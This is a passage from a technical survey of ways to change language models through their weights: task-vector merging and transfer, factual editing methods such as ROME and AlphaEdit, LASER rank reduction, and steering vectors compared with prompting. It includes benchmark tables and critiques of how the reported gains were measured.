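v = θ(reinforcement learning) − θ(supervised)

Since both models had seen the same problems, the subtraction should cancel what they learned in common. If both started from the same base, v equals τ(reinforcement learning) − τ(supervised). Adding v therefore also removes the effect of supervised training, which could account for part of any gain.

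They added v at full strength to Qwen2.5-Instruct, the developers' own instruction-tuned version. The last column shows the source model trained by reinforcement learning, which also received the prompt "Think step by step":

| | Unmodified | With vector | With vector and prompt | Source model with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 1.5B, HumanEval | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 51.8% |
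| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% | 57.3% |
| 7B, HumanEval | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% |

The 4.9-point gain on GSM8K reported in the abstract is the difference between the third and first columns, so it includes the effect of a prompt that the unmodified model didn't receive. The vector alone added 2.6 points to the 1.5B model and 3.6 to the 7B model, each in a single run.

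The starting scores are a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues listed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 88.2% on GSM8K, but here it scores 55.3%. Something about the prompt or the scoring apparently lowers the score by more than 30 points, and the vector may only be recovering a few of them. The starting score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, also looks too low. Three of the five tasks used here are multiple-choice, and guessing on those alone would give an overall score of about 11%, but the unmodified 1.5B model scored 6.7%. It was probably failing to give answers in a format the grader accepted. The largest gain in the paper, 12.3 points on this test, may therefore come mostly from fixing the format.

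Subtracting the vector lowered the 1.5B model's GSM8K score to 33.4%, even with the prompt. Adding a vector of the same size did no harm, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop, and the direction clearly affects GSM8K performance. But a direction that controls answer length or format could have the same effect, and a vector from reinforcement learning on programming raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points, nearly as much as the mathematical one. Zbeeb and colleagues also tested versions of GSM8K with larger numbers, added noise or shuffled sentences. The mathematical vector raised scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points on each, so the small gain is probably not luck.

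They attribute the transfer to the low loss along the line between their two source models. But that line does not pass through the Instruct model, so it is weak evidence of what adding the difference to that model would do. In practice, they require models with the same architecture and vocabulary, and preferably a shared pretrained ancestor.

### Moving fine-tuning between model versions

When a developer releases a new base model, everyone who tuned the old one has to start again. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried to avoid this by adding the old version's task vector to the new base. These are their results for taking the instruction tuning of Llama 3.0 8B and adding it to Llama 3.1 8B:

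| | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0's task vector | 79.8% | 29.9% | 83.3% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 50.3% | 80.5% | 72.9% |

The gains over the base model are far larger than those from the reasoning vector. On most of these tests, though, the merged model scores close to Llama 3.0 Instruct, which supplied the vector. It is not as good at mathematics as Llama 3.1 Instruct, because that improvement came from Llama 3.1's own tuning. The reverse transfer confirms this, since adding Llama 3.1's task vector to the Llama 3.0 base model raised its MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, well above Llama 3.0 Instruct's 28.8%.

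IFEval is an exception, where the merged model beat both Instruct models. Lin and colleagues also highlight the science test GPQA, where the merged model scored 32.6% and the two Instruct models scored 31.5% and 31.3%. A difference of about one point is weak evidence that the merged model surpassed them.

A task vector for an 8B model contains eight billion numbers, so the argument that a tiny update is too small to add new skills does not apply. Llama 3.1's vector could have given Llama 3.0 new mathematical ability or elicited ability it already had, and single-attempt scores do not show which happened.

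To find out when transfer works, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints saved while OLMo 2 7B was in pretraining. Checkpoints 1 to 3 come from 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps of training on general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage with more science and mathematics. They tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and swapped the task vectors. These are GSM8K scores for four of the five:

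| Checkpoint receiving the vector | No vector | Vector from 1 | Vector from 3 | Vector from 4 | Vector from 5 | Its own tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.2% | – | 14.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 32.0% | – | 22.6% | 24.0% | 60.4% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 27.5% | 68.6% | – | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 65.5% | 19.6% | 70.3% | 77.1% | – | 75.5% |

Vectors transferred well between checkpoints 4 and 5, but a vector from checkpoint 1 severely damaged both. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between nearby models and that stronger models make better use of transferred vectors. The experiment cannot clearly separate these explanations, because the two strongest checkpoints are also only 6,000 steps apart.

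Checkpoints 3 and 4 are just as close, but adding the vector from 3 improves 4, while adding the vector from 4 makes 3 slightly worse. The two vectors probably make different kinds of changes. Tuning raised checkpoint 3's score by 36 points, but checkpoint 4 had already learned most of the mathematics and gained only 11. Checkpoint 4's vector may mainly bring out knowledge that checkpoint 3 does not have.

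A damaged merged model can still be a good starting point for further tuning. With the vector from checkpoint 1 added, checkpoint 5 scored only 19.6%. Further tuning raised its score to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for tuning checkpoint 5 directly. Part of this lead may come from extra training, because the merged model benefited from two training runs on the same problems.

### Merging instruction following into a reasoning model

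Reasoning models are often worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models at following requests about length or format. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that trying to fix this by adding an instruction-tuned model's task vector can make a reasoning model omit the special marker that separates its thinking from its answer. After plain addition of the task vector of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B left the marker out of 6.4% of its IFEval responses. Without the marker, a long train of thought can count as part of the answer and break a word limit.

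The main directions in which the two task vectors changed each matrix hardly overlapped, with cosine similarities below 0.1. Having nearly orthogonal directions is evidently not enough to prevent interference.

To protect the marker, Huang and colleagues remove the part of the task vector that would affect it. Changing a matrix by ΔW changes its output for an input x by ΔWx. They therefore need ΔWx = 0 for the inputs that the matrix receives at the markers. With one such input, scaled to length 1, the formula is

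ΔW′ = ΔW − ΔWxxᵀ

Suppose x is (1, 0) and the rows of ΔW are (2, 3) and (1, 4). The rows of ΔW′ are then (0, 3) and (0, 4). The change in output is zero for the input (1, 0) and still (3, 4) for the input (0, 1). Fu and colleagues' edit against distracting information removed a direction from the outputs of components, whereas this edit removes directions from the inputs that the weight change responds to. Huang and colleagues collected the inputs from 150 reasoning examples and removed all the directions they span.

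Their second stage scales the rest of the task vector separately for each attention head. On example prompts, they measure how much the head attends to the instructions when the model writes the parts of its answer that the instructions govern (a), and how much it does so elsewhere (u). The head's coefficient is

(a − ρu) / (1 + u)

kept within fixed limits, where ρ sets the penalty for attending to the instructions in the wrong place. MLP blocks get the average coefficient of their layer's heads.

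| | Instruction following, four tests | Reasoning and general ability, nine tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.1% | 51.0% |
| Plain addition | 46.0% | 49.6% |
| RAIN-Merging without marker protection | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| RAIN-Merging without head scaling | 46.6% | 54.9% |
| RAIN-Merging | 48.1% | 55.6% |

With the full method, every IFEval response contained the marker. The merged model followed instructions better than the reasoning model but recovered less than half of the gap to the Instruct model. The 365 examples for the second stage came from IFEval, which is also one of the four tests. The IFEval score rose by 7.8 points, compared with 2.4 to 2.9 on the other three tests. Plain addition, which uses no examples, raised the IFEval score by 5 points, so the overlap probably accounts for only a small part of the full method's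 gain on IFEval.

More surprisingly, the merged model beats both of its sources in the last column. This is unlikely to be luck, because the same happened with all four other pairs of models that Huang and colleagues merged, from 1.5B to 32B. They suggest that the model's chain of thought improves because it follows instructions better, but their own analysis suggests that the gain comes more from the step between reasoning and answer. A language model graded the responses on a scale from 0 to 5. On AIME 2025, the coherence of the reasoning stayed at 4.50, while the agreement between the reasoning and the final answer rose from 3.60 to 4.10. GPQA showed the same pattern. The reasoning model sometimes worked out the right answer and then gave a different one, and merging made that rarer. This looks like obstacle removal, using a skill from the Instruct model.

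### Does a merged model exceed every source?

The eight CLIP tasks, the Llama transfers and a test in Turkish are good evidence that merging combines existing skills. In the Turkish test, Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on Turkish data and added the resulting vector to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This raised the score on a Turkish version of MMLU from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score as the tuned Llama 3.0 model.

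A merged model can also inherit faults from its sources. *ResMerge* (Sun, Hou and colleagues, 2026) merged three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. One had almost lost the ability to use tools, scoring between 0% and 6% on four tests where the base model scored 29% to 63%. Merging with TIES produced a model with the same fault. It beat all three sources on GPQA, but its average over twelve tests was 32.8%, below the base model's 34.3%. The paper's own merging method kept most of the tool use and combined the sources' skills, but its average of 41.1% was no higher than that of the best single source.

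In *No Task Vector Is an Island*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the stronger claim directly. They took models trained by reinforcement learning and used each as a teacher for a student with the same starting weights. In this "on-policy distillation", the teacher gives feedback on every token the student writes, as with the TinyLoRA students. They then merged each student with its own teacher. TSV-M in the table is a merging rule that reduces overlap between the strongest directions in each matrix.

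| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 60.1% | 37.5% | 69.5% |
| Student | 59.6% | 37.2% | 68.6% |
| Scaled addition, best setting | 60.5% | 37.5% | 68.9% |
| TIES, best setting | 60.4% | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| TSV-M, best setting | 56.5% | 38.5% | 69.3% |
| Plain addition, λ = 1 | 59.8% | 41.0% | 70.8% |

Seven of the twelve merges beat both sources. However, Zhou and colleagues tried several settings for each merging rule and reported the best result, which raises the scores even if no setting is truly better. Gains of 0.1 to 0.4 points could easily come from that choice alone. Plain addition with λ fixed at 1 has no setting to choose, so its results are the most trustworthy. It gained 3.5 points on programming and 1.3 on instruction following, and lost 0.4 on mathematics.

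The strongest case is the gain on programming, which is equivalent to about 12 of 342 problems, averaged over three repetitions. The teacher may not have trained for long enough, in which case moving its weights further in the same direction would help. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation on another model, SmolLM3-3B, by stretching the teacher's task vector to the length of the combined one. The stretched teacher vector scored 1.8 points lower than the combination and a stretched student vector scored 2.1 points lower, so the mixture of directions matters, at least at that length.

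It is less clear that the gain comes from combining a programming student with its programming teacher. When Zhou and colleagues added the teachers' task vectors for programming, mathematics, science, instruction following and tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 41.0% on programming, the same as with plain addition of the programming pair. Perhaps the vectors for other tasks also help with programming. But Zhou and colleagues report each source model's score only on its own specialty, so another source, such as the mathematics model, might already have scored 41% on programming. To show that a merged model exceeds every source, researchers have to test every source on the same task.

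Merging several specialties into one model usually lowers performance somewhat. For Qwen3-4B, merging the teachers' task vectors with TIES gave an average of 55.4% over the five areas, compared with 57.2% for the five separate teachers. The students' vectors merged better, reaching 56.2% with TIES, the same as the five separate students. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the students' largest changes overlapped less across tasks, though the pattern varied from task to task.

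Zhou and colleagues used a fixed recipe that averages the teacher's and student's vectors for each of three areas and adds up the results. On SmolLM3-3B, the merged model beat each of the three specialist teachers in that teacher's own area, by between 0.9 and 1.7 points. On Qwen3-4B, the same recipe averaged 56.7%, half a point below the separate teachers. The researchers do not claim statistical significance for any of these differences, so the evidence that merging can exceed every source is suggestive at best, and the gains are small.

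### Choosing λ compared with training the weights

Merging has a reputation for needing no training, but most methods use labelled examples to choose λ. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, asked whether this is a good use of those examples. With two task vectors, a search over λ₁ and λ₂ can only reach models of the form

θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

which all lie on one flat plane in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. The restriction acts as a form of regularisation, meaning a limit on how closely a model can fit its training examples. A search over two numbers can hardly memorise anything, for the same reason that the very small updates from reinforcement learning generalised well.

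Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using the same examples, choosing the best λ they could find and training the merged weights by gradient descent. They tested CLIP on nine image tasks, and Llama 3.2 1B and three Qwen3 models of up to 4B parameters on four language tasks. Training gave better results with every merging rule they tried, and on the image tasks it did so even with only one example per class.

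On the smallest CLIP model, training raised accuracy by 17.7 points over plain addition. A different choice of λ could have produced part of the change in the weights, but that part alone lowered accuracy by 0.04 points, so choosing a different λ could have achieved essentially none of the improvement. Sampling models at random, with one further direction added to the search, beat the best choice of λ by 3.7 points on the same CLIP model but made almost no difference on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B.

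On the image tasks, training the original pretrained model on these few examples beat plain addition and TIES with well-chosen λ. Training from a merged model did better still, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' finding that adding a transferred task vector gives a better starting point for further tuning.

The restriction helps when examples are extremely scarce. On two image tasks with 53 classes in total, choosing λ beat training the weights at the smallest sample sizes, because training overfitted. With more examples, training the weights did better.

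## Editing and compressing the layers that store facts

Adding a task vector changes nearly every weight in a model, which is excessive for correcting one outdated fact. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Hase and colleagues tested at different layers, changes only one matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly to study how models store facts, but other researchers soon developed it into methods for correcting those facts.

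### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. It takes three runs, shown here for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less probable.
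3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation helps to carry the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of its name. (As Hase and colleagues found, the tracing result is still a poor guide to which layer to edit.)

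### Writing a new fact into the matrix

ROME treats the output matrix W of one MLP block as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron values at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is what the block adds to the stream there, Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings and averages the neuron values to get k.
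2. It uses gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps v from changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that the key k now produces v, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The last step needs no training, because the best change has an exact formula:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

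The matrix C records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

C directs the change towards neurons that are seldom active in other text. Suppose the block has two neurons that fire independently. Both have the value 1 at the end of "Space Needle", but in ordinary text the first neuron's average squared value is four times the second's. The formula then puts 20% of the change in the first neuron's column and 80% in the second's. If a text activates only the first neuron, again with value 1, it gets a fifth of the push towards Paris, compared with half if the formula left out C. Like Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, this edit amounts to steering with a strength that depends on the text.

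*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once by finding the best overall fit and spreading the changes over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection that removes any part of the change that would alter the outputs for a sample of preserved keys, much as RAIN-Merging protected the marker at the end of a model's thinking.

### What the usual measures miss

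Researchers usually score a factual edit in three ways. For the Space Needle, they would check the following:

- *Efficacy*, or reliability, is success on the edited fact. "The Space Needle is in the city of" should now lead to "Paris".
- *Generalisation* is success on paraphrases, such as "To see the Space Needle, you have to travel to".
- *Specificity*, or locality, is how well other facts survive. The Seattle Art Museum should still be in Seattle.

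Meng and colleagues built a benchmark of false facts called CounterFact to measure all three. Its specificity questions are about neighbouring subjects, where an edit is most likely to spill over. They edited one fact at a time in GPT-J:

| GPT-J on CounterFact | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
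| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME is the only method here that does well on all three. However, CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

A model can also pass all three tests and still be unable to use the edited fact. For example, if asked which river runs through the Space Needle's city, it should now answer the Seine. To do this without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to recall Paris and then a fact about Paris. But ROME chose v to make the model write "Paris", so v may not affect later layers the way reading the word "Paris" would. The layers that recall facts about Paris may also come before the point where the model has recalled Paris.

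*MQuAKE* (2023) tested such questions on GPT-J, using real changes such as new heads of state. Most editing methods scored nearly perfectly on the edited facts, but the edited models did significantly worse than the unedited model on questions that needed several facts. Letting the models write out their reasoning helped a lot. This makes sense because once the model has written "Paris", it can look up the river as it would in any other text.

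Writing the same fact into several layers also helps. When *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) did this with ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on two-step questions rose by 15.5 points, which nearly doubled it but still left about two thirds of the answers wrong. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example of a different failure, in which an edited model states the new fact, then retracts it and answers from the old one. Several newer methods aim to improve answers to two-step questions, including the one in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026).

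### Success when the model writes its own answer

Even the high scores on the edited facts depend on an unusual way of testing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that models had answered wrongly, edited the models to give the right answers, one at a time, and asked the same questions again. Six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. The rates ranged from 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning and 58.5% for ROME down to 1.2% for GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate memory.

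Averaged over methods and three models, success on CounterFact fell from 96.5% to 55.7% when only the way of testing changed, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

The usual tests use "teacher forcing", which puts the correct answer into the model's input. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each word is one token. If the model would have started with "Albert", the test marks that word wrong, then supplies "Wilhelm" and checks whether the model continues with "Conrad". A model that gets the last two words right scores 67%, even though its own answer would have named someone else. The test also ends after three words, so it misses anything the model would have added.

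Yang, Sun and colleagues replaced these features one at a time on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Success on the edited question | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
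| No credit for partly correct answers | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The biggest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Some edited models repeat the correct name over and over. Others give the correct answer and then add an error, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", where the target was "April 1st". In these cases, the edit stored the answer, but it trained the model only to produce those few words, not to stop after them.

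*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) agrees that teacher forcing inflates scores, but argues that the realistic test is also biased. Most target answers are shorter than five tokens, while the language model that grades the responses may be given up to 512. This objection mainly affects the last row of the table. If it is right, the fairest figure for ROME is between 55.6% and 78.3%, still far below 98.5%.

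A perfect score on this test would show that the edit stored the answers in a usable form. It would be weak evidence of capability, because the researchers gave the model those answers.

### Damage from repeated edits

One edit usually does little harm, but the small effects on other keys add up over many edits. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, warned that editing can make models worse at tasks unrelated to the edited facts. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, reported that a model at first slowly loses earlier edits and some of its general ability, then suddenly stops producing coherent text. Yang, Sun and colleagues saw a similar collapse after 1,000 edits in a row. ROME and MEMIT ended with success rates of 0.2% or lower on all three models.

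AlphaEdit's projection should prevent this damage, and it provably leaves the sampled keys unaffected. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested this protection in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, efficacy on CounterFact was 99.3%, but specificity had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, so the protection did not extend to all neighbouring facts.

After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 50% on all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested. CounterFact only compares the probabilities of two answers, so this is no better than chance. Oddly, GPT-J's efficacy returned to 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and they could not say whether the recovery was real. Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1 after the same number of edits. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, possibly because their layers are built differently.

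*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a less restrictive form of protection than AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit rules out any change that would alter the block's output for a preserved key, but many such changes don't affect the text the model writes. CrispEdit fine-tunes the output matrices of five MLP blocks and removes from each training step only the part that would noticeably worsen the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

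LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), trains one part of the model on all the facts in small batches, instead of training repeatedly on one fact before moving to the next. Yang, Tang and colleagues compared it with other methods on Llama 3 8B Instruct after 3,000 edits, using facts from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and letting the model write its own answers.

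| | Edited facts, with instructions | Edited facts, question only | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 69.3% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 25.2% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 70.1% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 67.9% |

MEMIT destroyed the model, and AlphaEdit lowered its GSM8K score by 28 points. LocFT-BF and CrispEdit did almost no damage. Their slightly higher GSM8K scores are probably due to chance, since the test used only 200 problems. CrispEdit took four minutes, while AlphaEdit took over seven hours. But CrispEdit still failed on over 40% of the facts when the prompt contained only the question.

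Reported success rates for LocFT-BF conflict. Yang, Tang and colleagues reported 99.0% on the same model, also for 3,000 ZsRE facts and with the model writing its own answers, but the table shows 69.5% at best. Ikram and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and may not have found its best settings, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 30-point gap. Yang, Tang and colleagues also wrote 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B. They reported 99.8% success on the edited questions and 57.6% on paraphrases, while the model's average general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

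Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, wrapped one MLP layer in a separate memory that supplies a stored edit when the input resembles its key. They report an overall editing score above 0.93 after 50,000 ZsRE edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) presents a method that still edits the weights, but preserved more of Llama 3 8B's knowledge, mathematics and programming ability over 10,000 edits than AlphaEdit did. Newer methods can therefore prevent most of the damage that ROME and MEMIT caused, at least on the models tested. However, the best results at very large scales come from the methods' own inventors, and the LocFT-BF dispute is a reason to wait for independent tests.

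### Raising accuracy by deleting part of a matrix

ROME and its successors add information to a model. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that removing some can also make its answers more accurate. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), breaks a matrix into simple pieces, as TinyLoRA does, using the singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

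Each piece measures the input along the direction v, multiplies the result by its strength σ and outputs it along the direction u. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. LASER keeps the first few and deletes the rest, which gives the closest possible approximation to W with that number of pieces.

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3) is the sum of two pieces. The first has strength 5 and has 2.5 in every position. The second has strength 1 and has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 0), the full matrix gives (3, 2). After LASER deletes the second piece, the output is (2.5, 2.5), which keeps the average of the two entries but loses the small difference between them.

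Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix to reduce and the best number of pieces to keep, using 20% of each dataset, and tested on the rest. They repeated the search for every model and task. CounterFact here tests the original true facts:

| Accuracy before and after LASER | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Questions from Wikidata | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
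| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| HotPotQA (open-ended questions) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| Inferring gender from a biography | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |

Reducing MLP matrices in later layers produced the biggest gains, while reducing those in early layers hurt performance. GPT-J became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity on its training data rising from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0.

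To see why deletion might help, Sharma and colleagues looked at CounterFact questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER. The unmodified model often answered them with a common word such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the weak pieces of the matrix, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the weak pieces carry answers that conflict with the right one, leaving a common word as the most probable choice. Most of the recovered facts were rare in GPT-J's public training data. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) adds some support from simple, controlled settings, where cutting down MLP weights can help a model use the information in its prompt instead of common word associations.

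LASER is unusually good evidence for elicitation. The search only selects which matrix to reduce and how many of its pieces to keep. Those choices contain far too little information to supply thousands of facts, so GPT-J must already have stored them.

However, part of the gain may be a measurement artefact. On CounterFact, the model gets credit only if its next token is the answer, so a model that starts with "the" fails even if it would have gone on to name the right city. Making the model less likely to start with "the" would raise the score without making any fact easier to recall. The gain on the gender task is also weak evidence of better knowledge. GPT-J's accuracy rose by 27 points, but its loss, which also reflects how confident it is in wrong answers, got slightly worse, so LASER may have corrected a bias towards one of the labels.

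It is unclear whether the gains hold on newer models. The gain on CounterFact was only 2 points on Llama 2, compared with 11 on GPT-J. Later work has mostly tried to make the method more practical. *Compress to Impress* (2025) replaces much of the slow search with gradients computed on 100 examples, but its main comparisons again use GPT-J and RoBERTa, an even older model. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) aims mainly at compression and sets how much to delete separately for each layer. A test on a current model would need to let it write complete answers, so that starting with "the" no longer counts as an error.

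## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far compared a steered or edited model with the same model left alone, which doesn't show whether the change works better than a better prompt. When researchers did test a prompt, the lead over it was sometimes small. On GSM8K, for example, Kayan and Zhang's single vector beat the prompt "Let's think step by step" by only three points. AxBench, Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning more broadly.

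### What AxBench measures

AxBench measures how well a method controls what a model writes about, not how well the model solves problems. Each test pairs a concept with an ordinary request. If the concept were sailing and the request were for advice on boiling an egg, a good response would give the advice and also mention sailing.

A language model gives each response three marks from 0 to 2, for how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the text is and how well it answers the request. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

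score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero for any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a response full of ships scores zero if it never mentions the egg.

The concepts come from the features of sparse autoencoders, the networks that Venhoff and colleagues used to sort reasoning steps. There are 500 concepts for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and another 500 for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, each with 72 training examples. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the published scores:

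| AxBench score (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector, one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting performed best on both models, and its lead over LoRA was much bigger on the larger one. That may be because larger models follow instructions better.

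The trained vector and the mean-difference vector are each one fixed vector added at one layer, but the trained one scored two to three times as high. With a later training method, this kind of vector scored 0.606 and 0.892. So a poor result from a mean-difference vector is weak evidence of what adding a vector can achieve.

The sparse autoencoder result is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that these features come close to LoRA's score when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. This is plausible, because a feature can be active on texts about sailing without making the model write about sailing. But LoRA scored below prompting, so the correction doesn't change which method scored highest.

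This ranking may not hold for mathematics. An instruction to "be better at algebra", unlike one to "mention sailing", gives a model almost no information about what to do differently. Trained vectors also did much better on mathematics than AxBench's results would suggest, matching full tuning on most of the models that Sinii and colleagues tried. Comparisons on mathematics still need to include a prompted model, because a sentence of instructions might produce the same gain over the unprompted model.

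### Vectors that imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes a model's activations so that they could build a steering method that does the same. They ran a model over the same response twice, with and without the steering instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering is therefore a poor imitation of a prompt, because it adds the same αv at every token.

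Their replacement computes a separate strength for each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and the trained numbers w and b set its strength. The formula adds 0.8αz when w·h + b is 0.8, and nothing when it is −0.3. Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B also computes its strength from the current activations, but has no threshold that switches it off. Heyman and Vandeputte's strongest version on AxBench steers every layer and trains the steered activations to match those produced by prompting.

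This version scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, beating prompting on both. It improved by getting more of the concept into the text, but on the smaller model the responses answered the request noticeably less well. The comparison also gives steering an advantage, because the steering method learned from 72 AxBench training responses per concept, written by a frontier model, while prompting relied on the model's existing abilities.

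Heyman and Vandeputte's results on IFEval bear more directly on capability. They used an expanded version of the test with 12 types of formatting instruction, and trained separate steering for each type. Here it worked better to train for the desired response than to match the prompt's activations:

| Instructions followed | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
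| Neither instruction nor steering | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Steering in one layer | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| Steering in every layer | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
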